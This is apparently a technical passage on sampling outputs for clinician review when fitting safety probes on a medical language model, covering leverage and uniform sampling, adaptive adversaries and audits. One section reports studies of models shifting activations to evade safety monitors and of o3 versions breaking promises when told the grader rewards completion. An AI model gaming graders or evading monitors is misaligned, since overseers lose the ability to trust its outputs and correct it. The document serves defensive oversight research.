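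That experiment selected by uncertainty, not leverage, and the medical team can label only 0.5 per cent of its pool. The experiment is still good evidence that weighting can make a probe worse on real activations. A team that drew its sample at random and recorded the probabilities doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to use weights, because it can fit the probe with and without them and compare the two on its uniformly drawn test outputs. Labelling a fixed set of extreme rows rules out this comparison, because there are no sampling probabilities from which to compute weights.

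## When the reviewed model can influence which outputs are selected

The model under review writes the answers that clinicians judge, and its activations determine which answers they see. The previous sections treated the pool of answers as given, but the pool depends on the selection rule if the model would have produced different outputs under a different rule. Training can produce this dependence even without a plan.

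How much of the theory still holds depends largely on when the model exerts its influence. The relative-error guarantee holds wherever the rows and labels came from, as long as they are fixed before the random draw.

### What the model's behaviour can depend on

| Behaviour can depend on | What still holds | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about selection | Every earlier result, under its usual assumptions | Only what ordinary data can break |
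| Past training against the probe or reward model | The relative-error guarantee for a new pool with new labels | The old probe; selection rules that use its predictions; possibly every linear probe |
| The selection rule, but not the random draw | The relative-error guarantee for random draws | Fixed selection rules; claims about outputs outside the pool |
| Earlier selections | The guarantee for each round's own pool, given enough labels and a fresh draw | The usual label count for a single fit across rounds |

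A team is in the first position if it records a model's answers before deciding how to select them and knows that nobody trained the model against the probe.

Suppose instead that developers did train the model against an earlier version of the probe. Training then favoured outputs to which that version gave good scores, including mistaken ones, and may also have changed the activations. The new pool is still fixed before the sample is drawn, so new labels give the usual guarantee. But that guarantee is relative to the best linear probe, which may now be worse. If training raised the lowest attainable mean squared error from 0.05 to 0.20, a probe guaranteed to be within 10 per cent of the best could have an error of up to 0.055 before training and up to 0.22 after it.

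The old probe's predictions also become a poor guide to which outputs people should review. If the probe gives an unsafe answer only a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the A-optimal rule for logistic probes is about one-sixteenth as likely to select that answer as a borderline one, other things being equal. Leverage scores don't use the probe's predictions, so they avoid this problem.

If the draw is random, the relative-error guarantee holds even when the model knows the selection rule, because it covers every design matrix and every set of labels. A fixed rule, such as taking the answers with the highest leverage scores, has no such guarantee. Anyone with the rule and the pool can compute which answers will be selected, so the labels of those answers may differ systematically from the rest. The same problem arises when a random rule uses a predictable seed.

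Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for uniform draws in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. They compare an adversary that sees a clean sample before adding points to it with one that must choose the points without seeing the sample. An algorithm that runs on a small random subsample of the combined data behaves about the same against both, provided the full sample is larger than the subsample by a polynomial factor that also depends on the logarithm of the number of possible points. The random draw therefore removes the advantage of having seen the data, but the added points stay in the pool. Uniform sampling picks them roughly in proportion to their number, whereas leverage sampling may pick far more of them.

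The pool of outputs can depend on earlier selections when review continues from week to week, especially if one week's labels help train the model that writes the next week's answers. This can't happen within a single batch. Each week's pool is still fixed before that week's draw, so the guarantee applies to each week separately. But 500 reviews spread over ten weeks leave 50 per week, fewer than the probe's 100 coefficients.

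Simple weighted totals are more robust. The weighted count of unsafe answers is unbiased even if later answers depend on earlier selections, provided the team sets each answer's selection probability before a fresh random draw decides whether to review it, and the draw doesn't affect the clinician's judgement. Under these conditions each answer contributes its own label on average, although the variance of the count can still grow.

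### Strange outputs and the review budget

In the hand-worked example with a pool of 1,000 answers, leverage sampling splits 20 reviews evenly between the 990 common answers and the 10 rare ones. An answer that resembles the common kind therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of review, compared with 2 per cent under uniform sampling.

Adding 30 strange answers, ten in each of three new directions, gives the design matrix five columns instead of two. Its leverage scores then add up to 5, and each direction receives four of the 20 expected reviews. That leaves eight reviews for the original two directions, while the other twelve go to the strange answers, which make up 2.9 per cent of the pool.

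| | Original pool, uniform | Original pool, leverage | Enlarged pool, uniform | Enlarged pool, leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reviews: common | 19.8 | 10 | 19.2 | 4 |
| Expected reviews: rare | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Expected reviews: strange | – | – | 0.6 | 12 |
| Chance of review for one common answer | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Chance of reviewing at least one of ten unsafe common answers | 18% | 10% | 18% | 4% |

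The last row shows a hypothetical case in which ten of the 990 common answers are unsafe and have activations similar to those of the other 980. Leverage sampling was already half as likely as uniform sampling to find any of them. The strange answers reduce its chance further but hardly affect the chance for uniform sampling.

As with garbled outputs, the relative-error guarantee still holds, but meeting it takes more reviews. The leading variance of each original coefficient rises from σ²/10 to σ²/4, and the team would need 50 reviews instead of 20 to bring it back to σ²/10. The guarantee also provides little assurance about the ten unsafe answers. It limits the total squared error over the pool, to which ten answers out of 1,030 contribute little, and no linear function of the rows can separate them from the answers they resemble.

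Strange answers can take up only a limited amount of the review budget. A direction's total leverage is at most 1, however large the activations along it. Ridge leverage lowers that total further for a direction with little variance. When the team draws without replacement, a single strange answer takes at most one review. If the team keeps a fixed number of principal components, strange answers can't raise the total leverage, but those that vary enough can push an ordinary direction out of the selected components.

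A more serious problem is that the pool may not represent what the model does later. The large pool that Chen and Price require for predictions on new outputs doesn't help if the model behaves differently when nobody records its answers for review. If every recorded answer is safe but 10 per cent of later ones are unsafe, clinicians could label the entire pool correctly and still estimate the unsafe share of later answers as zero, and no method of selecting from that pool can correct the estimate.

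### Uniform sampling when outputs react to earlier draws

Computer scientists study data that changes in response to a sampling algorithm as a game between the algorithm and an adaptive adversary, which chooses each new element after seeing the algorithm's earlier selections or results. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, stress that adaptive inputs need not be malicious. On a film site, for instance, recommendations influence what people watch, which in turn influences later recommendations.

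Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, ask when a uniform sample still represents such a stream. They fix a family of subsets, such as "answers about heart disease", and require the sample to give every subset's share of the stream to within ε. Let R be the number of subsets and δ the allowed chance of failure. They prove that the following sample sizes are enough against any adaptive adversary:

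- for reservoir sampling, 2(ln R + ln(2/δ))/ε²
- for an independent draw on each element, an average of 10(ln R + ln(4/δ))/ε²

Reservoir sampling keeps a sample of fixed size k. The i-th element enters with probability k/i and replaces a random member of the sample. The sizes below are for an error of 10 percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of failure.

| Subsets whose shares must be right | Reservoir sampling | Independent draws |
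|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 4,382 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 8,987 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 18,198 |

For a stream fixed in advance, the standard Hoeffding bound gives sample sizes a quarter as large as the reservoir figures. A team that wants to estimate a few shares therefore needs a moderate amount of extra labeling to protect against outputs that react to the sampling.

The proof for a single subset relies on fresh randomness. The sampling probability is the same whatever the adversary submits next, so the expected change in the gap between the true count and the scaled-up sample count is zero. With many subsets, the adversary has an advantage because it can see which ones the sample happens to misrepresent and then make those errors worse, and the ln R term accounts for this.

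For fixed streams, the VC dimension can replace ln R. It is the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way, and it can be much smaller than ln R. For example, linear classifiers with 100 coefficients and no intercept have a VC dimension of 100. If each coefficient has 16 bits, there are 2^1,600 such classifiers, so ln R is about 1,100.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that the larger term is sometimes unavoidable. In their example the elements are numbers, and the adversary can make the sample consist of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so the sample median is badly wrong. The numbers must be extremely precise, since the formal construction uses at least 10^345 possible values for a stream of 100,000 elements. A row of 3,584 activations has more possible values than that, so the number of possible rows does not rule out the attack. But a model only answers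 the prompts it is given, so it can't submit arbitrary rows. And a team that asks about 100 kinds of answer only needs the sample size for 100 subsets.

Reservoir sampling is also a poor fit for human review because an answer can leave the sample after a clinician has read it. Keeping 500 of 100,000 answers would take about 3,150 reviews if clinicians read each answer as it entered. The team could wait until the end of the stream, but it would have no labels until then. Independent draws avoid the wasted reviews, though their proved sample sizes are larger.

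### Leverage sampling when outputs react

Ordinary leverage depends on the whole pool, so a team that must decide on each answer as it arrives can use the online leverage score instead. This is the answer's leverage among the answers that have arrived so far. *Online Active Regression* (2022) uses this score when data points arrive one at a time and labels are expensive, a setting close to continuous review.

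Deciding on each answer as it arrives inflates the scores even when the model doesn't react to the selections, because early answers look more unusual than they turn out to be. In the original pool of 1,000, the first common answer has an online score of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The rare answers follow the same pattern. The scores add up to about 7.5 for the common kind and 2.9 for the rare kind, instead of 1 each.

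*Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling* (2021) extended the theory of adaptive streams from uniform sampling to importance sampling, which includes sampling by online leverage. Jiang, Peng and Weinstein (2022), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Least-Squares Regression*, then greatly reduced the number of rows required. The table gives the orders of magnitude they report and evaluates them at ε = 0.5 and κ = 100, leaving out constants and further logarithms. Here κ is the ratio of the data's largest singular value to its smallest, so it is high when the rows barely cover some direction.

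| Setting | Rows kept | With 100 columns | With 10 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream fixed in advance | d log κ/ε² | 1,800 | 180 |
| Adaptive, 2021 analysis | d²κ²/ε² | 400 million | 4 million |
| Adaptive, 2022 analysis | d² log κ/ε² | 184,000 | 1,800 |

The proofs use a concentration inequality that requires knowing how much the rows will eventually vary in total along a direction. This total isn't known beforehand when the adversary is adaptive, so the 2021 analysis assumed the worst case that the singular values allow. Jiang and colleagues improve on this by running the argument for a series of guesses and stopping each run once its guess turns out to be wrong. One of the guesses is always close, and covering all of them adds only logarithmic overhead.

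Kenneth-Mordoch and Sapir (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Online Importance Sampling*, use a similar argument to show that online importance sampling estimates the sum of a stream of non-negative numbers about as well when the stream is adaptive as when it is fixed. Regression is harder because the sample has to be accurate in every direction. They check accuracy on a fine grid of directions, where the logarithm of the grid's size is proportional to d, and they need roughly d times as many rows as the best methods for fixed streams. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues prove that leverage sampling needs this extra factor.

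The result is reassuring in principle, but it gives the medical team almost no help in deciding how many rows to label. With 100 columns, the formula requires more rows than the pool contains. Reducing the columns to 10 cuts the required number of rows by a factor of 100, but it may discard the direction that matters.

These theorems also don't fully apply to human review. Jiang and colleagues compute their scores on rows that include the label, which they can do because their aim is to save computation. A review team doesn't have the labels yet. It can compute the scores without them and still use the theorems to show that the sample covers the directions of X, but this doesn't establish the part of the guarantee that limits the effect of errors in the labels. Extending the whole guarantee to hidden labels and rows that can react would require another proof.

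*Robust Algorithms on Adaptive Inputs from Bounded Adversaries* (Cherapanamjeri, Silwal and colleagues, 2023) studies the reverse situation, in which the rows stay fixed and an adversary changes a few labels at a time. It also shows that limiting the number of interactions helps, because answering Q queries that can depend on earlier answers takes about √Q copies of a data structure instead of Q. At that rate, 52 weekly rounds would take about seven copies. The copies use memory, though, and the paper doesn't show that the same saving applies to labels.

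### Corrupted pools and strategic subjects

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) considers an adversary who can replace the rows and labels of a fraction η of a pool of n examples. If the learner follows a fixed procedure, the adversary can work out which examples the learner will query, and the first ηn queries may all be corrupted. With n = 100,000, corrupting 0.5 per cent of the pool, or 500 examples, would be enough to use up the medical team's budget. If the team instead drew 500 examples uniformly, 2.5 of them would be corrupted on average.

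Their learner goes through the pool in order and keeps every classifier that has made at most ηn mistakes on the labels collected so far. It requests a label only when the remaining classifiers disagree about an example. At the end, it predicts only where they all agree. These predictions are certain to be correct if the true rule belongs to the chosen class and the adversary stayed within its limit.

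The method needs roughly θηn + θd labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the pool and η is the fraction of it that is corrupted. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how much of the data a group of similar classifiers can disagree about. With θ = 2, d = 100 and n = 100,000, the formula gives 400 labels when 0.1 per cent of the pool is corrupted and 2,200 when 1 per cent is, so the method saves labels only if corruption is rare.

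This setting is harsher than reviewing a model, where the model can influence the rows but clinicians supply the labels. A strange answer with an uncorrupted label is part of the pool, and the probe should learn from it. The theory's corrupted labels are more like the labels clinicians give when an answer misleads them, and leverage does not protect against those.

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) studies people who change their own features to get a better result, such as loan applicants who inflate a figure. Applicants know the current classifier and can change their features at a known cost. They do so only if the change secures approval and approval is worth more than the cost. Rejected applicants' features are therefore genuine, so the algorithm requests labels only for these applicants. It needs on the order of d ln(1/ε) labels, up to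 logarithmic factors, which matches the rate without manipulation.

It is not obvious how to apply the method to language models. Nobody knows how hard it is for a model to change its activations, or whether training effectively pushes it toward a particular score. The theory also assumes that the true features are spread uniformly over a ball, so that every ignored positive example has a mirror image among the negatives, but unsafe answers have no mirror images. A review team that read only the answers its probe flagged would never find the unsafe ones that the probe missed.

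### How much influence models have

A model could influence leverage most directly by changing its activations while leaving the text alone. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open-weight models in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They repeatedly showed each model a score computed from its own activations and asked it to raise or lower the score while the sentence stayed the same. Seven models showed no control. The other three moved the score by up to 2 points, on a scale where the middle 98 per cent of ordinary sentences span 100 points. In a separate test with eight models and six safety monitors, no model learned to lower a monitor's score, though one could raise it.

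An effect of that size would hardly change a leverage sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2 points is about 0.09 standard deviations. If an answer lies two standard deviations from the mean along one of 100 uncorrelated directions, moving it outwards by another 0.09 would add about 0.4/n to its leverage. The average answer's leverage is 100/n. Even a shift of this size in all 100 directions at once, which the study didn't test, would raise a typical answer's leverage by only about 16 per cent.

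The tested models have 9 to 32 billion parameters, and much more capable models exist, so the result is not an upper limit for current systems. Baldelli and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught models to evade activation monitors, so training may achieve what prompting did not.

Any model can influence its rows through the words it chooses, without special access to its activations, because different text produces different activations. When the models in the study could write their own sentences, two of them moved their scores considerably, one by 24 points. Other models of similar ability moved the same scores about as far by writing the sentences for them, so word choice seems to explain most of the effect.

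Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide evidence that the review process can affect that choice. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

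In one test, a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on coding tasks, while their choices between two authorities that were not graders changed little.

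This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can come to depend on what it has learned about its grader. A probe or reward model fitted to clinicians' labels can serve as a grader, so it is a realistic concern that behaviour could come to depend on the probe. The evidence that behaviour could depend on the selection rule is weaker, because the documents described what the grader rewards and no test described which outputs people would review. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that a released model would have.

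Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A pool of answers collected under good supervision could therefore look the same for both. Such a pool might not represent a model's later behaviour, because the difference would appear only where supervision is absent or flawed.

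Training can also make a model's outputs depend on which outputs were selected for review, even if the model represents nothing about graders or reviews. Suppose the five kinds of answer in the enlarged pool are equally good, and clinicians' grades have a standard deviation of σ. With four reviews of each kind, the reward model's estimate for each kind has a standard error of σ/2, and the highest of the five estimates will exceed the truth by 0.58σ on average. If developers then train the language model to increase its reward, it will produce more of whichever kind the clinicians happened to overrate. Leverage sampling limits this error better than uniform sampling, which would probably leave each of the four small kinds unreviewed.

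If the overrated kind grows from 10 answers to 500 by the next round of selection, its direction still has a total leverage of 1 and still receives about four of the 20 reviews. Each answer of that kind then has a 0.8 per cent chance of review, down from 40 per cent, even though the behaviour has become common.

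## Safeguards: random reviews, caps and checks on the sample

The simplest way to keep a growing behaviour under review is to draw part of the sample with equal probability from the whole pool. The fraction of the sample drawn this way is the uniform share, α.

### What a uniform share costs

With a uniform share of α, each draw picks output i with probability

π_i = (1 − α)·h_i/d + α/n

The leading variances all have the form Σ a_i²/π_i, where a_i depends on how noisy the labels are and whether the team wants accurate coefficients or predictions. Since π_i is at least (1 − α) times the leverage probability and at least α times the uniform probability 1/n, each term is at most 1/(1 − α) times its value under leverage sampling and at most 1/α times its value under uniform sampling. The same bounds hold for the total in any pool, provided the sample covers every direction. With α = 0.5, the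 variance is at most twice what the better of the two rules would give for that pool.

In the hand-worked pool of 990 common and 10 rare answers, a share of 0.5 gives each common answer a 0.5 × 1/1,980 + 0.5 × 1/1,000, or about 0.00075, probability of being picked on each draw. Its chance of being reviewed in 20 draws is about 1.5 per cent. The table compares other shares, and its last column shows the lower of the two limits that the formulas give.

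| Uniform share | Expected reviews of rare answers | Chance of review for one common answer | Chance of drawing no rare answer | Summed coefficient variance | Limit on that variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0% | One in a million | 0.20σ² | 0.20σ² |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 1.2% | 0.003% | 0.21σ² | 0.25σ² |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.26σ² | 0.40σ² |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.8% | 10% | 0.52σ² | 1.0σ² |
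| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0% | 82% | 5.05σ² | 5.05σ² |

The loss from an even split is much smaller than the limit. The split also lowers the average prediction variance from 0.10σ² under either rule alone to 0.07σ².

The uniform share matters more when strange outputs take up many of the reviews. In the pool with 30 strange answers, a common answer has a 1.2 per cent chance of review with an even split, compared with 0.4 per cent under pure leverage sampling. The uniform half alone gives every output in that pool a chance of about 1 per cent, however many directions the strange answers occupy. Ma and colleagues point out that such shrinkage also lowers the largest probabilities, which reduces the risk of using labels on outliers.

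A uniform share also limits the weights. Under uniform sampling every label has a weight of n/m, and with a share of α no label can have more than 1/α times that. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, give the corresponding limit for estimating an average over the pool. The variance per draw is at most

(s² + (1 − α)μ²) / α

where μ is the average and s² is the variance per draw under uniform sampling. The μ² term has a practical consequence. If 2 per cent of answers are unsafe and α is 0.5, the limit is 0.04 for the unsafe share but 1.0 for the safe share, although the two shares add up to 1. The weights in a sample rarely add up to exactly n, and this error matters far more for an average near 1 than for one near 0. The team should therefore estimate the unsafe share, or divide by the sum of the weights so that the two estimates agree.

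He and Owen also recommend fixing the number of draws of each type, such as ten uniform and ten by leverage, instead of leaving the split to chance. This can lower the variance and never raises it. Each label's weight should still come from the combined probability π_i, whichever type of draw picked it.

Another way to limit weights is to leave out the region where they would be too large. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) does this and reports better results than a mixture in its numerical examples, but the method introduces some bias. It is a poor choice for safety review because the outputs with the largest weights are the ordinary-looking ones, and leaving them out would hide any unsafe answers among them.

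### Choosing the size of the share

The usual advice to draw only 10 to 20 per cent of the sample uniformly comes from fixed pools. *A Statistical Perspective on Algorithmic Leveraging* (2013) tested several shares on simulated data with very uneven leverage. In one pool, the largest score was about two million times the smallest. Drawing 90 per cent uniformly did notably worse than pure leverage sampling, while drawing 10 per cent uniformly did slightly better. The uniform draws in those tests only had to prevent enormous weights. If the model under review might influence the pool, uniform draws also have to find outputs that leverage sampling misses, which justifies a larger share.

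The uniform share of a mixture should be small enough that the leverage draws cover every direction on their own. In another test, the same paper built a pool of 1,000 rows and 10 columns from 50 high-leverage rows and 950 copies of one ordinary row. Leverage sampling could determine all the coefficients from about 20 draws, while uniform sampling nearly always failed with fewer than 100 and needed more than 300 to succeed reliably. In the pool of 99,000 common and 1,000 rare answers, raising the uniform share from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the draws for the 50 rare coefficients from 128 to about 54, which is barely enough.

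When a selection rule relies on a pilot fit, the best share to draw from a fixed, safe rule depends on how good the fit is. The error bounds in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) involve a sum of the form E/α + α/(1 − α), where α is that share and E grows with the error in the estimated probabilities. The sum is smallest when α/(1 − α) equals √E, so the best share is about 0.09 if E is 0.01 and 0.5 if E is 1.

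*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses data to choose the share of uniform sampling in a mixture with uncertainty-based sampling. The method estimates an average by combining a model's predictions with weighted corrections from labelled examples. It uses an early batch of labels to estimate roughly where the predictions are wrong, then picks the share with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. The paper proves that, for large samples, the variance is no higher than under either rule alone, provided the method estimates the best share consistently. On a political survey, census data and three text annotation tasks, the tuned mixture was essentially never worse than either rule. Sampling by a language model's stated uncertainty was sometimes worse than uniform sampling, because overconfident scores led to tiny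 selection probabilities and very large weights. When the early batch was small, the tuned mixture moved towards uniform sampling.

This method is less suitable as a safeguard because its default mixture multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them. Halfway between leverage and uniform sampling, this gives the square-root rule, under which an output with almost no leverage still has almost no chance of review. The tuned share of uniform sampling can also fall close to zero if the early labels make the error estimates look reliable. A team worried about the model's influence should add the probabilities and set a minimum uniform share in advance.

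### Protecting the pool and the draw

A uniform share can't help if someone can change the pool after learning which outputs will be reviewed. The team should therefore freeze the pool before the draw by saving the outputs and activations and recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change. Anyone can later use the hash to confirm that the rows existed before the draw.

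Dated snapshots also help a team detect interference. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) distinguish data that was clean before later additions from data of unknown history. With the first, a team can test whether the additions make a classifier worse on clean validation data, but with the second it has no subset that it knows to be clean. A snapshot from before developers first trained the model against the probe lets the team make the first kind of comparison.

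The team should take the random seed from a fresh source after the freeze and keep it secret until the labels are in. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis consider secrecy about the method itself unreliable, so the team should assume that the selection rule is known and only the seed is hidden. The team should also draw the sample only once. If it draws 20 samples and keeps the one that looks most sensible, both the recorded probabilities and the weights are wrong.

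A cap limits how many reviews one group of outputs can take. It has to apply to particular directions, because plain leverage sampling already divides the budget equally between directions and the same cap on all of them would achieve little. In the pool with 30 strange answers, limiting each strange direction to two expected reviews instead of four would free six reviews. If these went to common answers, each common answer's chance of review would rise from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent, while the variance of each strange coefficient would double. Reviewers can't tell from the activations which directions to cap, since the rare condition and each strange direction all have ten outputs, so somebody has to read an example or two from each.

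Every conversation can have the same cap. To allow at most two reviews per conversation, the team scales down the inclusion probabilities in any conversation where they add up to more than 2 and passes the excess to outputs in other conversations. It then gives each conversation its own branch in the pivotal sampling tree, so the method never selects more than two outputs from it. Discarding a third output after the draw would also enforce the cap, but it would make the recorded probabilities wrong.

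If clinicians have to read a whole conversation anyway, the team could instead draw conversations at random and label every answer in them. The *Samplers* documentation for the software package glide-py describes this option for correlated data. With 20 answers per conversation and the earlier error correlation of 0.3, 500 labels from 25 conversations provide only about as much information as 75 independent labels.

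The team can also compute leverage from a different model's activations on the same text. The reviewed model can then only affect selection through the text it writes, not by changing its activations alone. There is some evidence that signals from another model can guide selection well. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a small Gemma model to choose test questions for much larger Llama models, and measured their errors more precisely than with random questions. But it selected by predicted error, and leverage adds a difficulty because the other model's directions may not match the columns of the probe. As a compromise, the team can divide the draws equally among uniform sampling, leverage from the reviewed model and leverage from the other model. By the same argument as before, the leading variance is then at most three times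 that of the best of the three rules.

The team should keep the selection rule, the list of selected outputs and the labels out of the reviewed model's training data. This is feasible for a probe that only monitors the model, but a reward model is used to train the language model, so its labels will influence later outputs. A team using a reward model should record a new pool of outputs after each round of training and keep some labels out of all training.

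### An experiment with mixed selection

*Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) tested whether mixing selection rules protects a classifier from an adversary who adds examples to the pool. A linear classifier was trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s, starting with ten labels and adding one per round from a pool of about 200 images. In each round, a simulated attacker who knew the classifier and the data created images on the classifier's current boundary and added the one expected to teach it least. The added images received correct labels, so any harm came from selection alone.

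Uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's image every time because that image lay on the classifier's decision boundary. It was the worst rule under attack, although it was the best otherwise. A second rule, which chose the image whose label was expected to improve the classifier most, reduced errors fastest at first but settled on a worse boundary, with or without the attack.

The mixtures used the second rule with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and uncertainty sampling otherwise. Under attack, mixtures that used the second rule more often did better. Without an attack, all three performed about equally, and Miller, Hu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from mixing as insignificant. Purely random selection did well under attack but poorly without one. On a simpler problem with two features, the attack on uncertainty sampling only delayed learning, raising errors for about the first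 15 labels.

These tests favoured the mixtures because the attacker chose images that the second rule would rate lowest, which that rule was therefore unlikely to select. An attacker who knew about the mixture could look for images that both rules rate highly. Uniform draws are harder to exploit because every image has the same chance of selection, but these tests did not include a mixture of uniform and leverage sampling.

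### A random sample for measuring error

The uniformly drawn test outputs serve as an audit sample. The team should draw them first, so that no later choice affects them, and never use their labels to adjust the probe. Testing on the fitting labels would make the probe look more accurate than it is. With 100 columns, 500 labels and noise of equal variance σ², an unweighted least-squares fit has an average squared error of about 0.8σ² on the labels it was fitted to and 1.2σ² on new labels from similar rows.

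Suppose clinicians review 300 randomly drawn answers and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.00994. The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most about 1 per cent. More generally, if none of n cases shows the event, the upper limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* attributes this rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to about 2.1 per cent.

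A clean leverage sample of 300 supports a weaker conclusion. In the pool of 99,000 common and 1,000 rare answers, it would include about 150 common answers, so up to 2 per cent of them could be unsafe. In the pool with strange answers, common answers make up 96 per cent of the outputs but receive only a fifth of the draws. The sample would include about 60 of them, so almost 5 per cent of common answers could be unsafe. In general, the limit depends on the smallest selection probability, which can be close to zero under leverage sampling. A mixture with a uniform share of α always gives a limit of 1 per cent divided by α, or 2 per cent for an even split.

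A probe can pass a random review of 300 answers with no failures found and still miss many unsafe answers. Suppose a failure is an unsafe answer that the probe classifies as safe. If 2 per cent of answers are unsafe and the probe misses half of them, its failure rate is 1 per cent, and it still has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The sample would also include only about three answers about rare conditions. Clinicians overlook some failures too, and if they recognize only 80 per cent of them, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent. The limit applies only if the team fixes the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps reviewing until it gets 300 answers in a row without a failure will eventually succeed at almost any failure rate.

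An audit of this size would use 300 of the 500 labels in the medical team's budget, leaving 200 to fit 100 coefficients. An audit of 100 labels would leave 400, but the limit would be 3 per cent. Neither option is comfortable, so we should ask whether evaluation can work with fewer labels.

### Measuring error with fewer labels

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each one. The overall failure rate is estimated by averaging the strata's sampled failure rates, weighted by the number of outputs in each stratum. This estimate is unbiased for any strata and any allocation of labels, as long as the team fixes both before the draw and labels at least one output in every stratum. A poor choice of strata can therefore waste labels but can't bias the estimate, even if the model under review influenced that choice.

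A sample chosen to fit a probe well can give a poor estimate of an overall rate. The variance of that estimate is lowest under Neyman allocation, which assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Suppose 1 per cent of the 99,000 common answers and 30 per cent of the 1,000 rare ones are unsafe. Neyman allocation would assign only 13 of 300 labels to rare answers. Compared with uniform sampling, it would reduce the variance by about 16 per cent, while dividing the labels equally between the two kinds, as leverage sampling does, would raise it by about 53 per cent.

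The standard deviations are unknown before labelling, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates them by having a smaller language model answer each question ten times. The method groups questions by how much the answers vary in meaning, then gives more labels to the groups with more variation. The table shows how many labels each method needed to estimate a larger model's score with the same squared error.

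| Test | Labels, uniform | Labels, stratified | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, academic subjects | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder reasoning | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench, images and text | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9 per cent. Software can check the answers in all four tests, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among clinicians.

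A large constant in the allocation formula keeps the allocation close to proportional. Apart from rounding, no stratum gets more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. If a sample of 300 drawn this way contained no failures, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be at most about 1.7 per cent. A plain random sample would give a tighter limit in that case, but stratification gives a more precise estimate when failures are fairly common.

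Active testing chooses individual outputs instead of groups. The best way to estimate a model's average error is to select each output with probability proportional to its expected error, which a second model can predict. Inverse-probability weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided no probability is zero. Berrada and colleagues tested this on text classification with Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models, which are now old. With budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32 per cent lower than with uniform sampling, equivalent to saving roughly a third of the labels.

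Wrong labels caused the method to fail in one case, where a large model helped to evaluate another of the same size on film reviews. Of the 45 examples on which the evaluated model had the highest loss, 75 per cent were mislabelled, and removing high-loss examples solved the problem. Presumably both models were confidently right about these examples, so each example had a small chance of selection and a large weight if selected. A clinician who mislabels an easy answer could distort an estimate in the same way.

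Liu and colleagues found that weighted active testing did not beat uniform sampling when models wrote free-form answers, and they attribute this to the weights. When the smaller model is confident about a question that is hard for the larger one, a single label can dominate the estimate. They saw this with two measures of uncertainty. Stratified sampling is therefore the safer choice for evaluating a probe on long medical answers.

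A team that uses active testing can estimate how precise its result is from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted errors and measuring how much their average varies. Berrada and colleagues found that nominal 95 per cent intervals for the size of the error were right 88 per cent of the time, and about 94 per cent of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. They have no proof that the method works in general.

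### Judging a finished labelling exercise

Someone who did not run the selection can check most of it from the records. The most useful check is to compare the selected sample with the random one. With inverse-probability weights, both estimate the same share of unsafe answers in the pool. If the selected sample gives 5 per cent with a standard error of 1.2 points, and 300 random reviews give 1.5 per cent with a standard error of 0.7 points, the gap is 2.5 times its own standard error. Chance rarely produces a gap that large, so wrong selection probabilities, skipped outputs or reviewers who recognized the selected answers are more likely explanations.

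We can use the weights to estimate how many equally weighted labels would be as informative about averages over the pool as the selected labels. A common approximation divides the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. In the hand-worked pool, 20 labels are equivalent to about 10 under pure leverage sampling and 15 with an even split.

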